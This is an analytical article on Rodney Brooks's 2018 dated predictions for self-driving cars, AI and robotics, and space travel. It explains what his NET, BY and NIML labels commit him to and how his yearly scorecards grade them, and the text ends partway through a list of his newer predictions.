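# Rodney Brooks's NET, BY and NIML Labels for Dated Technology Predictions

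## Why Brooks put dates on his predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks posted *My Dated Predictions* on his blog. The post has three tables of forecasts, running to the start of 2050, on self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Most entries have a year labelled NET ("no earlier than" that year) or BY ("by" that year). A few have only the label NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Brooks has publicly graded the entries every January since. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables but kept the yearly updates.

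Brooks knows the field as both an academic and a seller of robots. He joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and then led its successor, CSAIL, until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded three robot companies. iRobot built robot vacuum cleaners, and Brooks says 55 million of its cleaning robots are in homes. From 2012 to 2018, Rethink Robotics sold factories a robot with a torso and arms but no legs. Robust.AI, his current company, has mobile robots working in warehouses and factories across North America.

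Brooks's MIT positions give him no obvious commercial interest in how the forecasts turn out, but his companies do. Rethink was still selling robots when he published the tables, and Robust.AI is selling them now. It is less clear which way this would bias him. Robot sellers gain when customers have high expectations of robots, but humanoid start-ups are competing for the same warehouse customers as Robust.AI, and Brooks is one of their harsher critics. In the July 2026 post, while criticizing Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, for relying on remote staff, he said that his own firm's robots need none: "They just work." Robust.AI also reprints his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* on its blog. This interest is a reason for caution, though a dated forecast is easier to check for bias than a general opinion.

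### The promises of 2017

In September 2017, four months before the tables, Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay against what he called hysteria about AI. MarketWatch had just reported that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. Its graphic showed the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were doing that work and answered that there were none, adding that he knew of no realistic demonstration either. He was arguing against fears as much as hopes, including the fear that a very capable machine might pursue goals at odds with human ones, which he thought would never happen in the real world.

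The seven "sins" are habits of reasoning, and several concern what people infer from a demonstration. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 had none of this general competence, but people credited them with it. Verbs such as "learn" and "play" encourage this mistake because each has many meanings. Brooks calls them "suitcase words", a term he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A related problem is that nobody can name the limits of a technology far enough ahead of present experience, so nobody can refute a claim about it.

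Other sins concern time and change. Brooks cites the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He also thinks many AI researchers, like film-makers, imagine one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world. People also extend exponential curves too far, as Brooks himself once did to impress sponsors. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2003 and 160 in 2007, doubling every year. At that rate it would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year held 256. Customers had stopped asking for more storage once a whole music collection fitted in a pocket.

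Parts of the essay have aged badly. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That gap has closed, and by January 2026 he was crediting AI coding assistants with real progress. But the sin he carried over into the tables was the seventh, speed of deployment, which is about how long a technology takes to spread once it works.

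Brooks's main example was self-driving cars. In March 2017 Nextgov collected the companies' dates in *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. Elon Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York that year. Toyota and Nissan both named 2020, but Toyota meant a car that could join a highway and change lanes unaided, while Nissan meant one that could handle heavy city traffic. BMW and Ford named 2021. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* traced the optimism back to 2012, when Google's Sergey Brin promised self-driving cars for everyone in five years. In 2015 Google was promising a finished product in another five.

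Brooks copied a batch of such promises into a chart, apparently from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, which also records the October 2017 estimate by Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, of "no more than four years". Brooks (2023) explained that the chart was part of what led him to write his own predictions, and he has reprinted it repeatedly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, the chart held 23 promises, of which 17 had fallen due and none had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, it held 20, of which 18 had fallen due, and Brooks still counted no successes. That count is his own judgment and depends on his refusal to call Waymo's taxis driverless while people can still step in remotely to advise them. A more generous judge might count some successes, but would probably still find that the industry has generally missed its dates.

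### Making himself answerable

The forecasters faced few consequences for missing a date. Ford's 2021 target was still on Nextgov's list in March 2017, but Brooks noted in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017) that by August the company's new chief executive had dropped it and offered no replacement. When Brooks introduced his tables, he complained more generally that anyone can hold forth about the future of AI because "there is no responsibility for being right or wrong". He was referring to physicists, entrepreneurs and academics, and he included himself.

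To make his errors easy to find, Brooks attached explicit dates to his predictions and left the post on his blog, expecting copies to survive elsewhere on the internet. He also promised to review the predictions every 1 January for 32 years. He chose 32 because he would then be 95 and probably too tired to keep arguing about who had been right. He has not edited the original post since, even to fix typos. Brooks grades himself, which is an obvious weakness, but readers can compare his grades with the original wording and reach their own conclusions.

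Dates also do little good if the event is vague. Brooks had recently tweeted that people first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. In a widely shared reply, someone objected that the Apollo craft had used machine learning in the form of Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating a position from noisy measurements. Brooks answered that a Kalman filter stores nothing from one problem for use on a later one, so it does not learn in the sense anybody in the field means. He concluded that people would one day insist that things he had predicted for the future had already happened, and he tried to define his events with that in mind. His flying car, for example, must also drive anywhere a car can. Someone with a few hours of training and no pilot's licence must be able to get in, wearing office clothes, and travel 100 miles, much of it in the air, without filing a plan.

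Brooks meant the dates to lower expectations. The public feared that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs and hoped that safe roads or a settlement on Mars were close. Brooks thought the same exaggeration caused both the fear and the hope. Readers called him a pessimist, but he preferred "realist". By 2022 he was saying that the hype had influenced him too, and that some of his dates were too early.

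### How he chose the dates

Brooks first looks at how developed a technology is. If nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, he places it "a long, long way off", even if physics allows it. If it exists only in prototypes, he thinks it is still a long way off. If versions of it are already in use at scale and most of the remaining work is evolutionary, he thinks it may arrive before too long. He then asks how quickly people will adopt it, since a technology can work well and still attract few users.

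Brooks's example of an easy technology is the electric car. Its makers can draw on more than a century of work on brakes, steering, seats and windscreen wipers, along with suppliers who know how to produce them cheaply, and they can leave most of the car unchanged. Brooks also counts reusable rockets as easy. Engineers had mass-produced liquid-fuelled rockets since the German V-2 of the 1940s and had landed craft on downward thrust since the 1950s. The grid fins that steer SpaceX's returning Falcon boosters date back to Soviet theory of the 1950s. "Easy" here means that many of the problems have known solutions, though Brooks grants that the work still takes courage and invention.

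The hyperloop, a plan to send passengers in sealed capsules through a tube at hundreds of miles an hour, had almost nothing of this kind to build on. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to it. Brooks went through what its builders would have to invent:

- life support inside each capsule for the whole journey;
- stations that can close themselves off from the tube while other capsules pass;
- a way to rescue people from a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station;
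- a tube that keeps its shape while the ground beneath it drifts by a centimetre or so a year.

A hyperloop also needs insurance, rights to the route, and passengers willing to sit in a windowless cylinder. Brooks allowed for a notable demonstration before 2050 but ruled out a commercial passenger service. He wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every company formed to build a hyperloop had shut down by August 2026.

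This scale puts technologies in order but does not date them. The dates come from Brooks's judgement, which in 2018 rested on 42 years of watching AI and robotics, and nobody else could recompute them from the post. Some entries do show his reasoning. For a robot that can navigate almost any American home, he put a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035, a gap of nine years between the first and last dates. For a conversational agent that keeps track of a long exchange, he allowed only two years between demonstration and deployment, 2023 to 2025, because millions of people already had a device to run it on, such as an Amazon Echo.

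Hardware changes more slowly than software because it is expensive and its owners keep it, whereas a web company can release new code every hour at almost no cost. Brooks expected many of the cars sold in 2017 to be on the road in 2040. He had seen factories running PCs on Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and noted that even new factories use a type of controller that dates from 1968. Self-driving cars had also been slow to move from prototype to product. Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, but thirty years later there was still no deployment at scale. Brooks therefore tied his car milestones to businesses that could sustain themselves and spaced the dates out. He predicted driverless taxi services in ten big US cities no earlier than 2025 and in fifty no earlier than 2028.

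A reader of the 2018 post objected that it had taken only about 32 years to get from the first analogue mobile phones to the iPhone X. Brooks replied that the new phones could be introduced alongside the old system without anyone having to give anything up. Street space in a city is fixed, so giving driverless cars a lane means taking it from someone else, and each city has to settle that conflict separately. This is a good reply for driverless cars as he imagined them in 2018, with reserved lanes and districts, but it is much weaker for driverless taxis that share ordinary roads.

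Brooks also tested his approach on a case where he knew the answer, and it failed. Internet addresses under the old standard, IPv4, are 32 bits long, which allows about four billion of them, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that they would run out. By 1996 they had defined a replacement, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. There was no technical obstacle to adopting it. Based on his usual considerations (how fast people replace equipment, how mature the solution is, how badly they need it), Brooks would have expected IPv6 everywhere by about 2010. In 2014, 99 per cent of traffic still ran on IPv4, and at the end of 2017 the share of IPv6 ranged from under 2 to just over 20 per cent, depending on the kind of traffic. Network engineers had kept finding clever ways to fit more devices into the old system.

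Brooks was warning against optimism, but he acknowledged on the day he published that his own method erred towards it. He described no correction. His later prediction about electric cars also erred towards optimism. He said they would reach 30 per cent of US car sales no earlier than 2027, which some people complained was far too gloomy, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent.

Development runs late, just as adoption does. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in April 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013. The rocket first reached a launch pad nearly seven years after the announcement, on 28 December 2017, four days before Brooks posted his tables. By January 2026 it had flown 11 times, always successfully. The delay is evidence about schedules but not much evidence about whether a project will succeed.

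In the August 2026 post Brooks restated his argument as four clocks. Research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and often longer. Hype can build within months. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty. Forecasters go wrong, he argues, when they apply one clock's timescale to another. A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, so that ten years might now be enough for what used to take twenty or fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of his examples. The warning is fair but only a weak answer, because his intervals come from past technologies and cannot settle whether AI will follow the same pattern.

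### The three tables

The three tables have 43 rows in total. The one on self-driving cars is the longest, with 18. It covers driverless taxis, delivery vehicles and reserved lanes but also, despite its title, flying cars, the electric share of US car sales and a plan to carry private cars through tunnels on pallets. The table on AI, robotics and machine learning has 14 rows. Some are about opinion, such as when the popular press would start declaring that the era of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind the AI boom of the 2010s, was over. Others are about machines, from dexterous hands to a robot that seems as faithful as a dog. The space table has 11 rows, which include the hyperloop and range from the next private suborbital flight with people aboard to a permanent colony on Mars.

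## What NET, BY and NIML each commit him to

The 43 rows contain 53 dates, because some rows have two or three. In 2018 Brooks gave each label a one-line definition but did not specify whether a year meant its first day or its last. Examples in his first yearly scorecard (Brooks, 2019) show that a NET year means its first day and a BY year means its last. BY 2018 was correct if the event happened during 2018. NET 2019 was correct if the event did not happen before 2019, and NET 2020 would be wrong if it happened in 2019.

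In the table below, T is the date of the event and y is the year Brooks gave. An event that never happens counts as later than any date.

| Label | Brooks's commitment | What would prove him wrong | When readers can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET y | T is not before 1 January of y | The event happens before y begins | Wrong: the day it happens. Right: 1 January of y |
| BY y | T is no later than 31 December of y | Year y ends without the event | Right: the day it happens. Wrong: 1 January of the next year |
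| NIML | T is after 31 December 2049 | The event happens before 2050 | Wrong: the day it happens. Right: 1 January 2050 |

Brooks gave BY 2018 for the next private suborbital flight with people aboard, and Virgin Galactic made one on 13 December 2018. His prediction counts as correct only because BY 2018 includes 2018 itself.

A NET is wrong only if the event happens before the stated year, and a BY is wrong only if the event hasn't happened by then. A NET on its own is therefore correct even if the event never happens. For example, Brooks gave NET 2036 for a flying car that any US resident with enough money could buy, but noted that there might still be none by 2050. A later year makes a NET more likely to be wrong, because it rules out more time, and makes a BY less likely to be wrong.

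NIML ("not in my lifetime") is in effect NET 2050. Brooks defined it in 2018 as "not until after January 1st, 2050" and in 2019 changed this to beyond 31 December 2049, so an event on 1 January 2050 would contradict the first version but not the second. Brooks (2025) uses the shorter "not before 2050", which agrees with the 2019 wording. His actual lifespan does not matter. If a hyperloop opened in 2040, after his death, the prediction would be wrong even though "not in my lifetime" would be literally true. The prediction would be right if the hyperloop opened in 2052, even if he rode it at 97.

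The label NET was already common in rocketry before Brooks used it. NASA's *Launch Schedule* (2008) marks some dates with an asterisk meaning "No Earlier Than (Tentative)". Space.com's *The Complete 2010 Launch Forecast* (2010) lists SpaceX's second Falcon 9 as "NET Late August". Spaceflight Now's *Launch Schedule* still uses the abbreviation. Kennedy Space Center Visitor Complex's *A Guide to Acronyms Used at Kennedy Space Center* (2023) explains that NET is the earliest scheduled time for a launch and that the rocket could go later.

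NET means "no earlier than" both in launch schedules and in Brooks's tables, but a launch with a NET date has a rocket, a customer and a plan to fly soon after that date. Brooks's date of NET 2048 for a robot dog has no such plan behind it. Launch planners also change their dates whenever plans slip, while Brooks promised not to change his. Anyone used to launch schedules could easily read NET 2027 as "2027, or a bit later", but the label commits Brooks only to the claim that the event won't happen before 2027.

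### Windows and stages

Five rows have both a NET and a BY, which together make a window. For dexterous robot hands to be generally available, Brooks gave NET 2030 BY 2040, which covers the eleven years from the first day of 2030 to the last day of 2040. If the hands arrive in 2028, only the NET is wrong, and if they arrive in 2045, or never, only the BY is wrong. Because both can't be wrong, counting them separately always credits Brooks with at least one success. It is fairer to treat a window as one prediction that is correct only if both halves are. Brooks also wrote "(I hope!)" after the upper bound for robot hands, so it is hard to tell how much of that bound is a forecast.

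The other four windows are three to five years long. In one of them, Brooks gives NET 2019 and BY 2021 for launching people into orbit on a US booster, and BY 2022 for two different companies to have done it.

A BY date for one event and a later NET date for another also put the two events in order, which two NET dates cannot do. A reader of the 2018 post objected that a robot as intelligent as a dog should come before dexterous hands. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both and so "in some sense did not specify an actual order". He had overlooked his own BY 2040 date for the hands. He gave the dog-level robot a date of NET 2048, so if both predictions are right, the hands will come at least seven years before the robot.

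Three rows in the AI table give dates for one home-robot ability at successive stages, with NET 2026 for a demonstration and NET 2030 and NET 2035 for the two products. The labels do not commit Brooks to any gaps between these stages. All three dates would be satisfied if the demonstration came in 2034 and both products in 2035, or if no such robot were ever built.

The stages also depend on each other, because nobody can sell a working robot before building one. If the first demonstration comes in 2036, all three dates will be correct for the same reason, so counting them as three successes would overstate the evidence. If an affordable robot goes on sale in 2029, the 2030 and 2035 dates will fail together. The same applies across rows, since flying cars, for instance, cannot reach 0.01 per cent of US cars (NET 2042) or 0.1 per cent (NIML) until somebody sells them.

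Brooks does not always follow his own definitions. In July 2026 he wrote that the two product dates for the home robot, 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" because there had been no laboratory demonstration. But NET dates are lower bounds, so the lack of a demonstration makes them safer. His remark makes sense only if he now thinks of the dates as estimates of when the products will arrive.

### Mostly lower bounds

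The labels in the 2018 tables are distributed as follows.

| Table | Rows | NET | BY | NIML | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 18 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AI, robotics and machine learning | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Space | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The one date without a label is 2025, for the deployment of a conversational agent. NIML, like NET, is a lower bound, so 42 of the 52 labelled dates are lower bounds. If none of the events had ever happened, Brooks would have been right about all 42 and wrong only about the ten BY dates, a success rate of 81 per cent. A high count of correct dates is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

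Only nine of the 43 rows have an upper bound, so under these labels Brooks can be proved too pessimistic much more often than too optimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall, but most of the optimism he had in mind cannot count as an error under the definitions.

Still, Brooks took a real risk with many of the lower bounds, because they contradicted a company's promise of an earlier date. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks's date was NET 2026. The official schedule in early 2018 had people returning to orbit on a US booster that year, and Brooks said NET 2019. But a NET carries no risk if nobody informed expects the event sooner. How much credit Brooks deserves for each NET depends on what other people were predicting, which a simple tally of correct predictions leaves out.

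One of the dates has also changed. The 2018 post and the 2019 scorecard both give NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours. Brooks says he has never altered the text of the predictions, but by January 2023 he had NET 2021 in the same row, probably through a copying error, and he has repeated it since. The earlier year makes the bound easier to satisfy. It doesn't affect his grade, because he judged at the start of 2022 that no such service yet existed in any meaningful way.

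### Dates without probabilities

Brooks did not give a probability for any of the dates, which rules out two standard tests of a forecaster. His confidence did vary. He was "confident" that there would be no commercial hyperloop for passengers before 2050, but only hoped for dexterous hands by 2040.

The first test is calibration, which compares how sure a forecaster was with how often the forecasts came true. If someone gives many events a 90 per cent chance, about 90 per cent of them should happen. The second is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not:

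Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose three people publish the same ten NET dates, and nine of the ten hold. The first was privately 60 per cent sure of each date, the second 90 per cent and the third 99 per cent. The first person's Brier score is (9 × 0.4² + 0.6²) / 10, or 0.18. The second scores 0.09 and the third about 0.098. On these ten dates the first was too cautious, the second well calibrated and the third overconfident, but a reader who has only the published dates cannot tell them apart.

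If a reader assumed that Brooks was certain of every date and set each probability to 1, the Brier score would be the fraction of dates that failed, which is 0.1 in this example. The score would penalize him for a certainty he never claimed.

Probabilities would also have distinguished his bounds from his best guesses. Brooks could have given an event a 10 per cent chance of happening before 2027 and a 50 per cent chance before 2032. Readers would then know that he thought 2027 was early and that he expected the event around 2032. NET 2027 gives only the earlier year and doesn't show how unlikely he thought the event was before then.

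### Electric cars: a bound or an estimate

This ambiguity matters most for Brooks's prediction that electric cars would reach 30 per cent of US car sales NET 2027. He has since specified that he meant battery-electric cars, not hybrids. If NET sets only an earliest date, the prediction requires only that the share stay below 30 per cent until the end of 2026. That is compatible even with the most enthusiastic forecast in the comments on the 2018 post, a reader's bet on 50 per cent by 2030.

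For a while the bound looked as if it might fail. In January 2023 Brooks noted that electric sales in the third quarter of 2022 were up 68 per cent on a year earlier and had reached 6 per cent of the market. He calculated that growth of 50 per cent a year would take them to 30 per cent in 2026, a year too soon for his prediction. He called that growth a big "if", and thought 2026, 2027 and 2028 were all plausible.

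In the same scorecard he wrote that readers would know in five years whether the prediction was accurate, which would be the start of 2028, when the 2027 sales figures come in. But a NET 2027 prediction depends on the 2026 figures, which arrive a year earlier. Brooks was waiting to see whether the share would reach 30 per cent in 2027 itself, which tests the date as an estimate rather than as a lower limit.

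Growth then slowed. In the quarterly figures that Brooks collected, the electric share rose from 5.3 per cent at the start of 2022 to 8.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 7.4 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. It jumped to 10.5 per cent in the next quarter as buyers hurried to claim federal tax credits before they ended on 30 September. Automotive Fleet (2025) reported record sales of 438,487 electric vehicles in that quarter.

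A year later, sales were 40 per cent lower. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) gives 262,649 for the third quarter of 2026. Tucker's *EV Sales May Be Starting to Rebound in the U.S.* (2026) puts the share at 6.5 per cent, the highest since the credits ended. Cox had expected 8 per cent for 2026 as a whole, according to Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended*. The optimists would still have been wrong under a looser definition of an electric car. EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026), which draws on US government data, puts battery-electric cars at 6 per cent in the same quarter, and at only 23 per cent with conventional and plug-in hybrids included.

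The bound will now hold, because electric cars' share of sales was at most 6.5 per cent in each of the first three quarters of 2026. If total car sales are about the same in every quarter, the share for the year would be just under 30 per cent even if every car sold in the fourth quarter were electric.

Brooks has switched between the two readings when judging the prediction. In January 2024 he wrote that it had looked pessimistic a year earlier but now looked "at risk", although slower growth could only make a lower bound more likely to hold. In January 2025 he wrote that he had been "way too optimistic", and a year later that he looked like "an extreme optimist". In July 2026 he called NET 2027 "a solid prediction" and added in the next sentence that it was probably "wildly optimistic".

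Both verdicts are reasonable. Brooks was right by the definition of NET, and the people who called him too gloomy in 2018 were wrong. But 2027 was much too early as a forecast of the car market, and he deserves some credit for admitting an error he could have ignored under the NET label.

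## How the January scorecards grade each date

Brooks set out his grading rules a year after the predictions, in the scorecard of 1 January 2019. He left the original post unchanged and copied its three tables into the new one. In the copy he corrected one typo, kept his 2018 comments and added a fourth column for updates. Each update begins with the date he wrote it, in the form 20190101, so readers can tell what he knew at the time. He colours a predicted date once he thinks he can decide whether it was right.

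| Colour | Brooks's verdict | When he uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Accurate | The NET year arrives and the event has not happened, or the event happens by the BY year |
| Red | Too pessimistic | The event happens before the NET year, or before 2050 for a NIML |
| Blue | Too optimistic | The BY year ends without the event |
| Light blue | Too optimistic, although the bound held | The NET turned green, but the event is still missing years later |

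Brooks wrote that green means he got things "exactly right", which overstates what a NET can show. Light blue corrects for this in cases like electric cars, where the bound holds but the year was a poor estimate. In 2019 Brooks said only that he "may" start using light blue, and did not say how many years had to pass first.

### The colours in use

The first blue grade went to the prediction that two different companies would launch people into orbit, which Brooks had dated BY 2022. SpaceX launched two astronauts on 30 May 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had once been as far along as SpaceX's, failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test in December 2019 because of software faults, and valve problems stopped a second attempt in August 2021. The repeat test succeeded in May 2022, but Boeing had not flown anyone by the end of that year. In January 2023 Brooks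 wrote that his date had been too optimistic. This grade is among his clearest because anyone can check whether a second company launched people before 2023.

The red grade is much harder to check. Brooks had given the date NET 2021 to his prediction that venture capitalists would realise a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off. He admitted in 2018 that nobody would know exactly when this changed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) judged that many investors had already worked it out, and for the first time admitted to being too pessimistic. He gave no evidence about when they changed their minds, so the grade rests on his impression of the industry, though it counted against him. He said he had written the prediction out of frustration with investors, and called it "hot headed". A year earlier, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks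 (2020) had mentioned one date that he feared was too pessimistic, without saying which, so he may have seen the error coming. In January 2023 it was still his only red.

Brooks first used light blue for his prediction that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come NET 2021. He had expected it to be the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. No such lane existed on 1 January 2021, so he marked the date green and called himself "technically correct". By January 2022 builders were converting the left lanes of 101 into toll lanes, with no special equipment for driverless cars, and Brooks changed the colour to light blue. Since nobody was working on the idea, he asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" A consortium had worked on automated highways in the 1990s, but he thought such projects had ended once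 companies promised cars that needed no help from the road.

Brooks deserves very little credit for the date, since nobody was trying to beat it. Light blue is a good label for his mistake, because he had thought reserved lanes were a practical short cut and expected other people to agree. He still thinks they were technically feasible, but he misjudged what companies would choose to build.

He asked the same question about a second prediction, a profitable garage where cars park themselves (NET 2023). In January 2022 he was already sure this would not happen, again because nobody was working on it. A year later he graded the prediction correct, and the freeway lane was still the only prediction he had marked light blue. He may have thought it too soon to change the garage's colour, since its date had only just arrived, but the freeway lane had stayed green for only a year before he changed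 it.

A window can get two colours, one for each bound. For suborbital passenger flights more often than once a week, Brooks gave NET 2022 BY 2026. There were four flights in 2021, three in 2022 and seven in 2023, so the lower bound held easily. Virgin Galactic then stopped flying in June 2024 while it built new vehicles, and in January 2026 Blue Origin announced a two-year pause to concentrate on the Moon. In July 2026 Brooks conceded that the upper bound had been too optimistic, although he had introduced the prediction as one of two about space that unexpected events now guaranteed to be correct. His colours show one success and one failure, but the window failed as a single prediction.

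### The tallies

In January 2019 Brooks counted five greens and no other colours. Four dates had come due by then, and he had called one more early, which accounts for all five:

- academic criticism of deep learning (BY 2017);
- similar criticism in the technical press (BY 2018);
- a private suborbital flight with people aboard (BY 2018);
- people reaching orbit on a US booster (NET 2019);
- two paying customers looping around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy rocket (NET 2020).

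The entry on academic criticism should not count as a forecast, because its BY 2017 deadline had passed when Brooks published the tables on 1 January 2018. He commented beside it that this was "already happening".

Brooks reported the same five greens in January 2020, though by his own rules he had earned a sixth. He had labeled "a few handfuls" of paying suborbital passengers NET 2020, and the only suborbital flight with people aboard that he knew of in 2019 had carried three. He copied the sentence about five greens unchanged into the next two scorecards. The 2021 post also includes the line "No Tomato dates yet" (tomato is his shade of red), despite his admission about the investors in the same post.

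In the next reliable tally, from January 2023, Brooks counted 14 greens (four of them new), one red, one blue and one light blue, for a total of 17 graded dates in five years. Only six BY dates had come due, and Boeing's had failed, so at most five of the greens were upper bounds. At least nine were lower bounds, which turn green if the predicted event has not happened before the date.

Brooks (2024) cut the explanation of the colours to one sentence and dropped the count. He also removed most of the old comments, so the 2023 scorecard is the best single source for his reasoning over the first five years.

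### Early calls

Brooks sometimes grades a prediction before its date arrives. He first did this in January 2019, for the trip around the Moon. SpaceX had moved the flight from Falcon Heavy to a larger rocket still in development, and no longer expected to fly before 2023, so Brooks marked NET 2020 as correct. Grading it early carried almost no risk, because his prediction specified a Falcon Heavy.

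He took a much bigger liberty with the hyperloop, which he had labelled NIML. In January 2024 Brooks called that prediction "26 years early", on the grounds that no operating company was still working on the idea. The only closure he described was Hyperloop One's, the day before. Even if he was right about the other companies, somebody could found a new one at any time before 2050. A regular passenger service by then still looks very unlikely, but nobody can confirm the grade until 2050.

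On 26 July 2026, Brooks graded seven more dates before they came due. He marked the four due around the end of 2026 with one asterisk and the three due about a year later with two.

| Event | Date | Brooks's reason for calling it |
|---|---|---|
| Suborbital flights more than once a week | BY 2026 * | Both companies had paused their flights |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 * | Axiom, which organises such trips, had no flight in 2026 |
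| A major city closes a district to human drivers | NET 2027 * | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US sales | NET 2027 * | Their share was far too low |
| Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities | NET 2028 ** | Waymo could not expand that fast |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 ** | Nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks |
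| Robots carry packages from a vehicle into a house | NET 2028 ** | Nobody had given a plausible demonstration |

Grading a date before it arrives is a forecast. When Brooks coloured the care robot's date, he was predicting that nobody would deploy one in the next 17 months. The lack of a demonstration is good evidence for that prediction, because a machine that lifts frail people out of bed needs a lot of testing before anyone can sell it. It would be weaker evidence for a similar prediction about software, which can reach the public soon after it first works.

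Brooks can call a NET early only as right, and a BY early only as wrong. Eight of these nine early calls were on lower bounds, so the practice has mostly made greens appear sooner. Brooks has not said what he would do if one of the calls turned out to be wrong, but he plans to mention each prediction again when its date comes up, and the freeway lane shows that he is willing to change a colour.

### The date that changed

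The slip from NET 2022 to NET 2021 in the date for the first driverless taxi service first appears in the January 2022 scorecard, in which Brooks also graded the prediction correct. The 2020 and 2021 scorecards had the original year.

Under Brooks's own view of the taxis, either year gets the same grade. Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public in October 2020, so anyone who counts that as the first real service would mark both dates wrong. The error changes the grade only for someone who thinks the first real service began in 2021, which would make NET 2021 right and NET 2022 wrong.

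In the same post, Brooks also misremembered his prediction for paying suborbital passengers as no earlier than 2022, but the date in his table was NET 2020. This made no difference either, because only about six people had paid by the end of 2021. Both mistakes look like carelessness.

### Grading his own predictions

Brooks grades his own predictions, and an obvious objection is that someone else should. He could have posted them on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where each question has written criteria and someone other than the forecaster decides the outcome. Forecasters there also enter probabilities, which Brooks never gave.

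His published rules partly address this concern, because the original wording is public, the comments are dated, and he does not accept bad luck as an excuse. In January 2021 Brooks refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for their missed dates. He argued that people who predict too early have underestimated the unexpected, and that the pandemic was one more unexpected event. He applied the same standard to his own prediction about suborbital flights. Blue Origin paused its flights after NASA gave it a chance to land astronauts on the Moon. Nobody could have foreseen that in 2018, but Brooks still graded himself too optimistic.

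These rules make it hard for him to rewrite a prediction unnoticed, but he still decides what its words mean. For instance, he predicted that BY 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he decided that this had happened, because outlets such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold. The Economist's headline was about AI's limitations starting to "sink in", not about the end of an era, so an outside judge might well have coloured that date blue.

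In January 2022, Brooks asked whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field and answered, "Probably not." He also wondered whether confirmation bias was affecting his view that the press was about to move beyond the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation.

An outside judge would not have changed the grade for Boeing's date, but a platform would probably have rejected the predictions about investors and the press or made Brooks define them more precisely. The objection is therefore a good one for the vaguer rows, including some where Brooks graded himself harshly.

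### Retiring the tables

By January 2026 few dates were still to come, and Brooks announced that he would drop the three long tables during the year. He did so in the July post, which his blog lists under 26 July 2026. That post has a final, shortened version of the tables, with the coloured dates but without the eight years of comments he had planned in January to include. Readers who want his reasons still need the earlier scorecards, chiefly those of 2023 and 2026.

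After the seven early calls, Brooks counted 19 predictions still open, five of them NIML. These are 19 dates from 17 rows, since dexterous hands and the home robot each have two dates left. He had graded the other 34 of the 53 dates in the original tables. Only two of the open dates are upper bounds: BY 2031 for a city district without human drivers, which he already considers "in grave danger", and BY 2040 for dexterous hands. The other 17 are lower bounds. None of these can turn blue, though Brooks could still colour a NET light blue if it holds and the event is years late.

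Brooks intends to keep summarising progress in all three fields every 1 January and to return to individual predictions as they come due. He will also follow five newer predictions, which are quite different from the set he had promised. In January 2025, he said he would publish predictions for the decade to 2036 on 1 January 2026, providing "a new density of predictions" with "real meat" for readers to check (Brooks, 2025).

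What appeared instead was a list of five that he had posted on social media on 26 March 2025. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, predicted that:

- successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, and will matter mainly for materials and physics;
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, and how often people have to intervene will determine whether they make a profit;
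- robot hands will remain "pathetic" beside human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems;
- researchers will find several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner;
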